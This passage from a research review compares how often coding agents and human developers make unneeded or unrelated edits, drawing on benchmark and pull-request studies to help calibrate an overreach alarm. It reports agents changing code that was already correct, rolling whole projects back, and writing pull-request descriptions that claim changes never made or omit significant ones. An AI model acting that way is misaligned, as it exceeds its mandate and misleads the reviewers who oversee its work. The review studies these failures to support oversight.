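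Reviewers may well tolerate most unrelated edits, but the 11.9% and 1.9% figures can't show this because both studies sampled only failures. Calculating how often reviewers let unrelated edits pass also requires the number of pull requests that contained them. For example, if reviewers objected to unrelated edits in 12 of 1,000 pull requests, they let 70% of the pull requests with such edits pass if there were 40, and 94% if there were 200.

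### Does a mixed change make review worse?

There is more reason for an alarm to flag harmless-looking unrelated edits if those edits make code review worse. Two experiments tested whether they do, with mixed results.

Tao and Kim had 18 computer science students answer questions about 12 mixed changes, such as what a change did and whether anything in it was wrong. Each student saw half of the changes file by file, as usual, and the other half sorted into groups of related edits. Students scored an average of 9.4 with the groups and 7.9 without (p = 0.01), but were no faster with them. Tao and Kim used only changes that their program had split the same way human judges did, so the result shows the benefit of a good split.

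Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, ran a more realistic test with 28 professional developers and students. The participants first trained by adding features to a small Java game, then reviewed a change to it of about 100 lines across seven files. The change combined a refactoring with new behaviour for one of the game's enemies, and the researchers had planted three bugs in it. Half of the reviewers got everything in one pull request, and the other half got the refactoring and the new behaviour in separate pull requests.

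| Outcome, 14 reviewers per group | One mixed pull request | Two separate ones | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Complaints about code that was fine | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more bugs, and they understood its purpose equally well either way. They made fewer mistaken complaints when the change was split, but I wouldn't rely on that result, because it comes from seven comments in total and di Biase and colleagues chose not to correct for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for just the three kinds of comment would require p below about 0.017.

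With 14 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in bugs found. And 100 lines is not much to review. The median pull request is even smaller, at 20 changed lines according to earlier work that di Biase and colleagues cite, but mixing changes could affect review quite differently at 1,000 lines.

Reviewers were asked to find functional problems, but they volunteered 26 suggestions about things like readability and maintainability. In a real project, the developer would probably have acted on some of them. A merged pull request can therefore contain clean-ups that the ticket never mentioned but a reviewer requested, and those edits are within the mandate by the time they are merged.

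### What the written rules ask for

Google's guide, described in the first section, applies its rules to the whole change under review. The Linux kernel's rule of one logical change applies to each patch, and kernel developers often send several patches together as a series. A series can therefore do several things, provided that each patch does only one.

The three-commit version of the timeout pull request follows the kernel rule because its commits are separated by purpose, but under Google's guide the reformatting and the change to the shared setting should not be in the same review. Neither rule settles whether the developer should have changed the shared setting.

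Developers can also split a change only so far. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel guidelines require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series, so that developers can test any point in the history when they hunt for a bug. In one of the paper's examples, one edit replaces the only entry in a list of storage systems and another changes the default to match. If either edit goes in alone, the program looks for an entry that isn't there and crashes. An alarm that counted the second edit as unrelated would be flagging a change the commit needs in order to run.

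Developers seem to be less strict in practice than these rules require, since 22% of the GitHub pull requests and 42% of the Office changesets could apparently have been split. But those developers were not working under Google's or the kernel's rules, so the figures don't measure how often people break them. A team with a written rule can use it to decide which edits are acceptable, but needs its own data to find out how often people follow it.

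### Occurrence is not acceptance

"The human rate" of unrelated edits could mean any of three things at review, and they answer different questions.

| Rate | Use for an alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of *submitted* changes that contain unrelated edits | Comparison with what an agent first submits | Fair for large separable parts (22% and 42%), poor for small extras |
| Share of *accepted* changes that contain unrelated edits | Estimate of the false alarm rate, if accepted means acceptable | Many commit studies, including Tao and Kim's 17%, but they rarely establish what a reviewer saw |
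| Share of submitted unrelated edits that reviewers *accept* | Evidence of what reviewers tolerate | Not measured by any of these studies |

Comparing an agent's submitted pull requests with humans' merged ones can make the agent look worse than it is. Suppose human developers submit 1,000 pull requests, 220 of which contain an unrelated edit. Reviewers have the edit removed from 70 of them, and all 1,000 are merged. Now only 15% of the merged pull requests contain an unrelated edit. An agent that includes unrelated edits in 22% of its first submissions would seem much worse than the humans, although its rate is the same as theirs before review. The real figures, 22% of submitted pull requests splittable and 17% of committed revisions mixed, come from different projects and methods, so the gap between them may have nothing to do with review.

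To measure the third rate, researchers would have to label the unrelated edits in the first version of each pull request and follow them until the merge. Code review systems that keep earlier versions and comments already hold most of the data this requires.

Even then, an edit can survive because nobody noticed it. Tao and Kim describe a JFreeChart revision in which one line switched a setting from false to true, under a message that mentioned only synchronising with another branch, and they warn that reviewers could easily miss such a line. In an Ant revision, a developer renamed a parameter and forgot to update the line that used it. The tests passed, and the same developer fixed the mistake two revisions later, with a message that began "wrong assignment after I renamed the parameter". The higher shared default in the timeout patch is just as easy to overlook. If a reviewer approved it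 without seeing it, it would enter the records as an accepted human edit, and an alarm calibrated on those records would let similar edits through.

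## Given the same task, do agents make more unneeded edits than humans?

When a task calls for a real change, agents mostly don't make more unneeded edits than humans. Recent agents write longer patches than developers do for the same issue, but the extra length is largely tests and documentation, and about the same share of their code is necessary. Some models do clearly worse than developers, though, and agents often edit code when they should leave it alone.

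The human rates above come from many projects and kinds of work, so an agent could look careless by comparison simply because it had harder issues. Coding benchmarks avoid this problem by giving the agent an issue that developers have already resolved, along with the project as it was just before the fix. The agent's patch can then be compared with the *developer patch*, the change that the human made. The comparison is still slightly unfair to agents, because the developer patch has been reviewed and the agent's patch has not.

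### Reverting a patch one block at a time

The most direct comparison comes from Goel and colleagues, whose test for unneeded code was discussed earlier with the timeout patch. They collected 7,660 patches that solved their tasks, written by 18 models running in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, and 932 are for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer feature-building tasks in five programming languages.

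They reverted each block of changes in turn and counted it as needed only if the task's tests then failed. Changes separated by only one unchanged line counted as one block, as did a whole new file. They also sorted the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.

The score for the patch is its *necessity precision*, the share of its blocks that are needed:

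NP = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k

Here k is the number of blocks, and nᵢ is 1 if the tests fail without block i and 0 if they pass. The main measure, *code necessity*, is the same share calculated for code blocks alone.

Suppose an agent resolves the timeout ticket by changing five separate blocks of code, and the task's test checks that a payment goes through when the response takes 20 seconds.

| Block | What happens to the test without it | Needed? |
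|---|---|---|
| Defines a constant, `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT = 30` | Fails, because the name is now undefined | Yes |
| Uses the constant in place of 10 | Fails, because the shop gives up after 10 seconds | Yes |
| Rejects orders with no items | Passes | No |
| Tries again if the payment service refuses the connection | Passes | No |
| Renames a variable in another function | Passes | No |

Two of the five blocks are needed, so the code necessity is 2/5, or 0.4. A developer who only changed 10 to 30 would have one block and a code necessity of 1.

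A patch with a single block of code always scores 1, however long the block is, because reverting it removes the whole fix. An agent could rewrite 50 lines in one block to change one number and still get a perfect score. The method can also be too strict when two blocks each fix the bug on their own. The tests still pass when either one is reverted alone, so both look unneeded even though the patch has to keep one.

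### Longer patches, mostly because of tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. The ratio shrinks once tests and documentation are out of the count:

| Lines counted | Agent lines per developer line, median model | Range across the 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| All changed lines | 2.33 | 0.94 to 5.10 |
| All lines outside test files | 1.09 | 0.79 to 2.03 |
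| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.36 |

The 2.33 is not a fair comparison, because it includes the agents' tests but not the developers'. SWE-bench accepts only pull requests that changed at least one test file (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026), so all of these developers edited tests too. But the benchmark sets their tests aside for grading, and the "developer patch" contains only the remaining changes. About 82% of the agents' patches included edits to a test file, so the agents may have edited tests less often than these developers did.

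Goel and colleagues also sorted the agents' *extra edits* by type, counting all edits to tests plus every other block that was not needed to pass the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, which has much bigger tasks, 58% were code.

The agents' tests seem worth having. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. An alarm based on total lines would penalize agents for writing useful tests, so it should at least leave out test files.

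### Code necessity in agents and developers

On SWE-bench Verified, average code necessity was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers, meaning that 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in an average developer patch. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. But when each model is compared with the developers only on the tasks it solved, the developers lead by an average of half a percentage point, so the DeepSWE result is best read as a tie.

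The 14% is lower than the 33% of developers' blocks that Goel and colleagues found unneeded because the two figures are averaged differently. The 33% pools the blocks from all patches, so large patches count for more. The 14% is an average over patches, and half of the developer patches have only one block of code, which can't be unneeded. Pooling the agents' blocks the same way gives about 26%. Among patches with at least two blocks of code, developers average 0.729 and agents about 0.75, so the near-tie does not depend on the single-block patches.

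An alarm that goes off at any unneeded block of code would have a false alarm rate between 14% and 50% on ordinary developer patches in SWE-bench Verified. The rate can't exceed 50% because half of the patches have only one block, and those can never trigger the alarm. It can't be below 14% because the unneeded share averages 14% across patches, and no patch can be more than 100% unneeded.

Of the 18 models, 11 left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three left significantly more. Those three are all from Google's Gemini Flash line (3.6, 3.7 and 3.8) and scored 7 to 10 points below developers. On DeepSWE, two models were significantly worse than developers and none were significantly better.

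Goel and colleagues replayed the agents' logs to find the step in which the agent wrote each block of code. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while writing their fixes and only 4% while exploring or debugging, so an alarm that looks for forgotten print statements would miss nearly all of it.

The human rate varies a lot between benchmarks. Goel and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with two models, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. Developers' code necessity there was only about 0.5, against 0.6 for both models. Their score is low because their patches are large and the tests exercise less than half of the code, not because they were more careless. The human share of unneeded code is therefore 14%, 21% or 50% depending on the benchmark, and a team that applied one of these figures to its own projects would be using a number that mostly reflects the quality of another project's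 tests.

All of these patches solved their tasks, so the results don't cover failed attempts, which could well be messier. Goel and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included the SWE-bench Verified issues. If a model has memorized the developer's fix, its patch could look more like a human's than its patch for a new issue would.

### Why a stricter check reverses the result

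Some "unneeded" code is useful, but no test exercises it. To find it, Goel and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write short programs that call the changed code with various inputs. They ran each program on the project with the full patch, with the patch minus the block being checked, and with the developer patch. Under the stricter check, a block also counts as needed if the developer patch behaves like the full patch and not like the version without the block.

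In the five-block example, suppose the developer's fix also rejected orders with no items. The agent's check for empty orders would then count as needed, and the score would rise from 2/5 to 3/5. The second connection attempt would still count as unneeded because the developer's version makes only one. The rename would too, because it doesn't change the program's behavior.

Averages on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on which check one uses:

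| A block of code counts as needed if … | Developers | Agents | Agents' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 0.864 | 0.887 | +2.3 |
| the tests fail without it, or it makes the program behave as the developer patch does | 0.970 | 0.925 | −4.5 |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes the program's behaviour in any way | 0.970 | 0.978 | +0.8 |

The difference changes sign in the middle row because that check compares the developer patch with itself, so any developer block that changes behaviour always passes. The second connection attempt would have counted as needed if the developer had added it. An agent's change in behaviour counts as needed only when the agent happens to make the same choice as the developer. The checks in the top and bottom rows treat agents and developers alike, and agents do slightly better on both.

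The middle row therefore can't show whether agents over-edit more than humans, but the data behind it are useful for an alarm. Of the 3,559 unneeded agent blocks that Goel and colleagues checked this way, 36% did the same thing as the developer patch. Another 45% (1,586 blocks, or roughly one for every four patches) added behaviour that the developer patch does not have, 12% made no observable difference, and the rest were mixed or matched neither version. The blocks that added behaviour are much closer to overreach than unneeded code in general, although they would also include extra safety checks.

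That one-in-four figure can't be compared with a human rate, because the check makes the developers' rate zero by construction. Measuring a human rate would require a second developer to resolve each issue independently, so that the two human patches could be compared.

### Patch size varies with the agent and the benchmark

Older agents show much larger differences in size. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, compared patches from five agents on SWE-bench Verified, whether or not the patches worked. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the averages were:

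| Source of the patch | Lines changed | Files edited |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 39 | 1.3 |
| Agentless | 22 | 1.0 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23 | 1.0 |
| SWE-agent | 102 | 3.0 |
| OpenHands | 474 | 5.2 |

Agentless and AutoCodeRover lead the model through a fixed series of steps, while SWE-agent and OpenHands let it decide what to do next. The freer agents wrote far more. On issues that a person could fix in under 15 minutes, OpenHands wrote 857 lines on average, while developers wrote about 20. Ceka and colleagues describe a problem that a developer solved in 7 lines by going back to Python's default behaviour, while an agent wrote 53 lines of fallbacks and extra checks.

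Much of the extra length in agents' patches was unneeded. *Refine After Generation* (2026) reports SWE-agent patches that were about eight times as long as the developers'. After automatic trimming, they were only 25% longer than the developers' and solved 24 more tasks than the untrimmed versions.

Newer models' patches are closer in size to developers' patches, but the difference still depends on the benchmark. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) examined 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved across five benchmarks. The model's typical patch was about the same size as the reference patch on three of them, larger on FeatBench, and smaller on FeatureBench. The smaller size on FeatureBench may be partly because comments and built-in documentation make up a third of the reference lines, and an agent can pass the tests without writing any of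 them.

Patch size also varies by model. Among solved tasks, 17% of patches from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 changed roughly as many files as the reference patch, compared with 54% from Opus 4.6. With the Qwen models, 60% to 70% of successful patches changed more than twice as many files as the reference. Shayanfar and colleagues conclude that a reference patch is "a comparison point, not a prescribed patch size", and that a team should measure what is normal for its own agent before adding automatic checks on size.

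### Refactoring on the same Java issues

Agents refactor in passing less often than humans do, at least in the one direct comparison here. Tian and colleagues used 128 Java issues from Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark that extends SWE-bench to other languages. They found refactoring in 36.72% of human patches and 21.43% of agent patches. Human patches averaged 1.75 refactorings, compared with 0.66 for agent patches.

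Because each agent patch has a human counterpart for the same issue, Tian and colleagues could also pair them up:

| | Agent patch has refactoring | Agent patch has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patch has refactoring | 398 (10.78%) | 942 (25.52%) | 1,340 |
| Human patch has none | 393 (10.65%) | 1,958 (53.05%) | 2,351 |
| Total | 791 | 2,900 | 3,691 |

Agents refactored in 30% of their patches for issues where the human did (398 of 1,340), and in 17% where the human did not (393 of 2,351). Some issues evidently make refactoring more likely for both. But about half of the agent patches with refactoring were for issues that a developer had resolved without it, which the agents' lower overall refactoring rate does not show.

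The human figure comes from only 128 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 45%. The agents' 3,691 patches are repeated attempts at the same 128 issues, about 29 per issue, by three agents and 12 models, so the agents' figure is less precise than it would be with 3,691 independent patches. Even if we pessimistically count them as only 128 independent patches, the agents' interval would be about 15% to 29%, which barely touches the human one, so the gap is probably real for these agents.

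These results come from 2024 and 2025 models, so they can't be used to judge current ones. Many of the agents' patches also failed to resolve the issue, whereas the human patches are the benchmark's accepted solutions. An agent that leaves a task unfinished has less occasion to refactor, which may explain some of the agents' apparent restraint.

Tian and colleagues also report that agents used more types of refactoring than humans, 73 against 46. But the agents had 29 times as many patches, which gave them far more chances to produce a rare type, so this isn't good evidence that they tend to vary their refactorings more. The most common types are more informative. Agents favoured naming part of a long expression, which is a small local change, while humans more often moved a piece of code into its own method.

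All of these figures exclude two agent patches that each rolled an entire project back to an earlier version. One changed 476 files and the other 111, and the detector wrongly counted the result as 1,122 refactorings. Excluding them makes sense in a study of refactoring, but for an overreach alarm they are the two most important patches in the collection. Even if they were included, an average rate would reveal almost nothing about them.

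### Were the refactorings necessary or safe?

Tian and colleagues asked two AI models to judge the refactorings in the agents' patches. A refactoring was "necessary" if the issue couldn't be resolved without it, and "safe" if it was compatible with the rest of the code, for example by not breaking a call from elsewhere.

| Verdict | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and safe | 32% | 35% |
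| Necessary but unsafe | 22% | 7% |
| Unnecessary but safe | 12% | 17% |
| Unnecessary and unsafe | 34% | 41% |

The judges called 46% and 58% of the refactorings unnecessary. They found at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 71% (DeepSeek) and 50% (Gemini) of the patches they assessed. The abstract gives this result for agent-generated patches in general, but the judges saw only patches that contained refactoring. As a share of all 3,691 patches, the figures are about 15% (DeepSeek) and 11% (Gemini).

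Humans did not check the verdicts on any large scale, and the two judges disagree by a factor of three about how many necessary refactorings are unsafe. Some independent evidence supports the worry about safety. Patches with refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling than those without it, after adjustment for task, model, agent and patch size. In one patch, the agent pasted a test class over an unrelated file, which made an otherwise correct fix unusable.

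The judges did not assess the 47 human patches with refactoring. Human refactoring might be judged "unnecessary" just as often, since developers often tidy code simply because they are working on it. The 46% and 58% figures are therefore not evidence that agents' refactoring is worse than humans', and they can't be used as agents' excess over a human baseline.

### Bugs with a known smallest fix

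A developer patch is one acceptable fix, and often not the smallest. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built tasks for which the smallest fix is known. They took 400 short Python functions that came with tests, broke each one by adding one or two small bugs, such as a wrong comparison or list index, and kept it only if the tests then failed. Undoing the damage is the smallest fix. They then measured how much further each model went:

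excess = d(model's version, broken version) − d(original version, broken version)

The distance d is the number of tokens (the words and symbols of the code) you must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token, undoing the bug is a distance of 0.01. A model that replaces 21 tokens has a distance of 0.21, so its excess is 0.20.

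The average excess across 50 model configurations was 0.195, close to that example. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 when changing one line would have fixed the bug. Asking the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut the average by a third, to 0.131. The excess fell for all 50 configurations, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 points. Whoever sets an alarm should therefore calibrate it with the same instructions the agent will receive in use.

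Zhu and colleagues also sorted 530 especially large repairs from five leading models by what the models had added or changed. A repair could fall into several groups:

- 64% added broad checks or fallbacks.
- 63% solved the problem again from scratch instead of patching the existing code.
- 35% changed what the function returns or what else it affects.
- 24% added features, such as plots or reports.

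The changed outputs and side effects matter most for overreach, since other code may rely on the old behaviour.

No developers repaired the broken functions in this experiment, so it has no human baseline. Three experienced developers did compare pairs of repairs, and in 95% of the decided cases they found the one with less excess easier to review. But an excess of zero is a theoretical minimum, and a human who opened a fragile function to fix one line might well add a check too. The 0.195 therefore shows that models do more than they have to, but not whether they do more than people would.

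That accounts for much of the apparent conflict with the necessity results, which compare agents with developers rather than with the minimum. The blind spot in the block-by-block method could explain some of the rest. If GPT-5.4's 60 lines formed a single block, reverting it would bring the bug back, and all 60 lines would count as needed. The blind spot probably doesn't hide much excess in Goel and colleagues' data, because the median model there wrote 14% fewer lines of code than the developers. It could still hide excess in individual patches, so an alarm that uses necessity should also count lines of code.

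### When the right change is no change

Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench to test what agents do when a ticket describes a bug that someone has already fixed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developer's fix, and gave the agent the old issue. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation, but any change to the working code counted as a failure. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

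The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models changed code that was already correct:

| Instruction given with the issue | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 44% | 64% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 35% | 53% |
| Reproduce the bug first, and change nothing if it is gone | 20% | 12% |

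Failing to notice the earlier fix explains only some of the unneeded edits. According to an AI judge that read Sonnet 4.6's logs, the model realised in about 80% of runs under both "reproduce" instructions that the bug was already fixed. Yet it edited the code much more often when it hadn't been told that doing nothing was acceptable.

The best instruction, which permits the agent to change nothing, also made both models miss more needed changes. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 150 cases in which an earlier fix was wrong or incomplete, so the agent needed to change something. With no extra instruction, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77% of these cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 71%. With permission to change nothing, those rates rose to 94% and 81%.

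FixedBench has no human comparison group either. A competent developer would presumably close most of these tickets without touching the code, but the study didn't test this. The missing baseline matters less than usual here, because once a team knows that a ticket is out of date, the acceptable amount of new code is zero, whatever humans tend to do. The hard part is detecting that a ticket is out of date. Running a test for the reported bug before the agent starts would help, where such a test exists.

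These tasks come from the same benchmark on which agents matched developers for necessity, and involve the same kinds of projects and issues, but they need no change. Every task in the necessity comparison required a change, so that comparison could not reveal this failure. Real ticket queues contain both tickets that need a change and tickets that don't. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports. A baseline drawn only from completed human fixes would leave out every ticket that a developer rightly closed with no patch.

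### Which model matters more than human or agent

Code necessity differs more between models than between agents and developers on average. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranges from 0.765 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a spread of 18 points, while the average gap between agents and developers is 2.3 points under the task's tests and 4.5 under the stricter check. On DeepSWE, the spread is 14 points and there is almost no gap with developers. The pattern is weaker for refactoring. In Tian and colleagues' study, the share of patches with refactoring ranges from 11% to 29% across models, a spread only slightly wider than the 15-point gap between agents and humans.

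Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily make fewer unneeded edits. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, Goel and colleagues found no relation between success and necessity on that benchmark. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and necessity was −0.59).

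In the same study, the software around the model had little effect on code necessity. When Goel and colleagues ran some of the models in other tools, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, average necessity changed by less than two points. The older size comparisons found very large differences between SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless, but they measured lines and files, not necessity.

The human rate can't replace an agent's own rate when setting an alarm. About 14% of the code blocks in an average developer patch are unneeded, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If one threshold were set from the human figure, Luna could write twice as much unneeded code as usual without triggering the alarm, while Gemini's ordinary patches would trigger it constantly.

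## Do agents' pull requests in real projects cover more than humans' do?

Agents' pull requests seem to combine more kinds of work than humans' do, at least in the one close comparison, which covers Claude Code in early 2025. Much of the extra work may be tests, and public records don't show how much of it the developers requested. The agents' pull requests aren't consistently larger than humans'.

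On the same benchmark tasks, agents mostly made no more unneeded edits than developers did. In a real project, though, a developer decides which tasks the agent gets, writes the instructions, and may rework the result before anyone else sees it.

### The same developers, with and without Claude Code

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and 567 made without it, by the same developers in the same 157 open-source projects. The agent pull requests date from the tool's first nine weeks, late February to the end of April 2025, and each has "Generated with Claude Code" in its description. Where there weren't enough ordinary pull requests from those weeks, the researchers used older ones, from as far back as April 2024.

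They then labelled random samples of the merged pull requests by type of work, using ten labels and allowing more than one per pull request. Of the 213 agent pull requests, 85 (39.9%) had more than one label, compared with 27 of the 221 human ones (12.2%). A gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling.

| Label | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 31.0% | 30.8% |
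| Feature | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Refactoring | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Build configuration | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Style | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Automated checks | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Performance | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version updates | 3.8% | 10.4% |

### How much of the gap is tests?

The most common combinations in the agents' pull requests were a feature with tests (9.0%), a refactoring with tests (7.7%) and a bug fix with tests (7.7%). The total used to calculate these percentages is unclear, but it is probably not all 213 pull requests, because that would mean about 52 combinations with tests, and only 40 pull requests had a test label.

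A feature and its test are arguably one piece of work. The labelling scheme that Watanabe and colleagues borrowed labels a feature with a test as a feature, because the type of change takes precedence over the type of file. They dropped this rule to allow several labels. They would therefore count a pull request that raised the payment timeout and added the test from the earlier example as having two purposes, even though Google's guide calls for both in the same pull request.

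But tests account for no more than about two-thirds of the difference. Even if all 40 pull requests with a test label were among the 85 with several labels, ignoring tests would still leave at least 45 with several purposes. Those 45 are 21% of the agents' pull requests, compared with at most 12% of the humans'.

Documentation could account for the rest. It made up another 47 labels on the agents' pull requests, so tests and documentation together could cover all 85. But many of the 85 could instead mix a bug fix with an unrelated refactoring, and only a full list of the label combinations would show how many do. Until then, the 39.9% is evidence that Claude Code's pull requests contained more, but not that they overreached. An alarm that counts purposes should at least treat tests and documentation as part of the work they support.

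The comparison has two other weaknesses, which probably push in opposite directions:

- The agents described their work in much more detail, with a median of 355 words to the humans' 56. An extra is easier to label when the description mentions it, and human developers often leave theirs out. The true human rate could therefore be higher than 12.2%.
- The labelled samples include only merged pull requests. Reviewers rejected 16.2% of the agents' pull requests and 9.0% of the humans'. If mixed pull requests fail more often, the gap was wider at submission.

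### Larger studies disagree about size

In the same study, both agents and humans changed a median of two files in their first submissions. Agents added a median of 48 lines and humans 24, while deletions were about equal.

Most of the larger comparisons use AIDev, a public collection of more than 900,000 pull requests by five coding agents, with a smaller human set. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, took popular Python projects from it and gathered their pull requests up to November 2025. They then compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones, drawing equal numbers from each project and period. They measured the differences with Cliff's delta:

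δ = P(agent > human) − P(agent < human)

P(agent > human) is the chance that a randomly chosen agent pull request is larger than a randomly chosen human one. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to be larger, and 1 means every agent pull request is larger than every human one. Researchers usually call a delta between −0.147 and 0.147 negligible.

| Agent, compared with humans | Files touched | Lines changed | Commits |
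|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.255 | 0.287 | 0.074 |
| Devin | 0.031 | 0.269 | 0.344 |
| Cursor | −0.127 | −0.044 | 0.010 |
| OpenAI Codex | −0.040 | −0.101 | −0.255 |
| GitHub Copilot | −0.187 | −0.174 | 0.171 |
| All five | −0.066 | −0.018 | 0.060 |

For the five agents together, the differences from human pull requests are negligible. Claude Code's pull requests tend to be larger than humans', and Copilot's tend to be smaller. Claude Code's delta of 0.287 for lines means that a random Claude Code pull request is larger by line count than a random human one about 64% of the time. The Claude Code figures rest on a small pool, since the Python projects had only 166 of its merged pull requests to sample from.

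Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) also used AIDev in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, but found a clear difference in the other direction. They compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones and report that the human pull requests touched more files (a delta of 0.45), changed more lines (0.32) and had more commits (0.54).

The commit result is hard to reconcile with the study's own totals, which give an average of 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one. A few agent pull requests with huge commit counts could explain the discrepancy, as could a counting problem.

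The two studies probably conflict because Ogenrwot and Businge did not match pull requests by project. The usual size of a pull request varies a lot between projects, so a difference between pooled groups may come more from the projects than from who wrote the code. Also, about three-quarters of the agent pull requests came from Codex. The matched result is more reliable, and it gives little reason to expect agents' pull requests to differ much in size from humans'.

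Neither study counted purposes, and a one-line change like the shared setting in the timeout example would barely register on any of these measures.

### Refactoring that the commit message doesn't announce

Agents often refactor without announcing it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Refactoring*, ran a refactoring detector on 14,998 agent commits to Java projects and found 51,412 refactorings. They counted a commit as announcing refactoring if its message matched one of 87 patterns developers use to describe such work. Commits that didn't announce any contained 18,801 of the refactorings (36.6%).

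For an alarm, the number of commits matters more than the number of refactorings. The detector found refactoring in 5,789 commits, of which 3,907 announced it. An alarm for unannounced refactoring would flag the other 1,882, which are 17% of all commits that did not announce refactoring. These 1,882 commits contain an average of ten refactorings each.

The real share of unannounced refactoring is probably higher than 36.6%, because the patterns are very broad. They include words beginning with "fix", "add", "chang" and "improv", so a commit with the message "Fix payment timeout" would count as announcing any refactoring it contains.

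But refactoring that a commit message doesn't mention may still have been requested by the developer, needed for the fix, or mentioned in the pull request's description. Horikawa and colleagues did not calculate a human figure for this measure, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues had earlier found that human developers often leave refactoring out of their commit messages too. Codex also made 89% of the commits, so the 36.6% mostly reflects one agent. The figure is a good reason not to rely on commit messages, but it isn't evidence that agents leave out more than people do.

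### Descriptions that don't match the code

A reviewer can more easily judge an extra edit if the description mentions it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev on how well the description fits the code:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

*Scope* compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. *Files* checks whether the types of file mentioned in the description, such as tests, changed. *Task* checks whether the wording suits the type of work. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, which 406 pull requests (1.7%) had. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and under 1% for the other three agents.

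A minority of these mismatches involve changes that the description left out. People sorted 432 pull requests whose descriptions were wrong or partly wrong. The most common problem (45.4%) was a description that claimed changes the agent never made, while 22.0% left out significant changes. If the 22.0% share also holds among the 406, about 0.4% of agents' pull requests had seriously understated scope.

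That is probably too low, since the score caught only 55% of the serious mismatches in a sample of 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand. Of the mismatches it flagged, 74% were real. The score is also poor at detecting small edits. If an agent changed the shared timeout without mentioning it, the one extra line would hardly affect the score.

Pull requests with a serious mismatch took 3.5 times as long to merge as the others, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0. But the 55.8-hour average covers only 115 pull requests, and a few very slow ones inflate it. The breakdown by agent leaves out three of the 115, and the remaining 112 average about 34 hours. The delay also comes mainly from Codex. Mismatched pull requests from Claude Code, Copilot and Devin were merged faster than the others, although there were only 14 of them.

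Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. More than half of the mismatched ones came from Copilot, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so many of these pull requests may have been unfinished.

There is no human rate for serious mismatches between descriptions and code. The closest evidence is Ogenrwot and Businge's comparison of descriptions and diffs, which found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than humans' did. Their method measures the overall similarity of the two texts, so a description could score well and still leave out an important edit.

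### Why reviewers reject agents' pull requests

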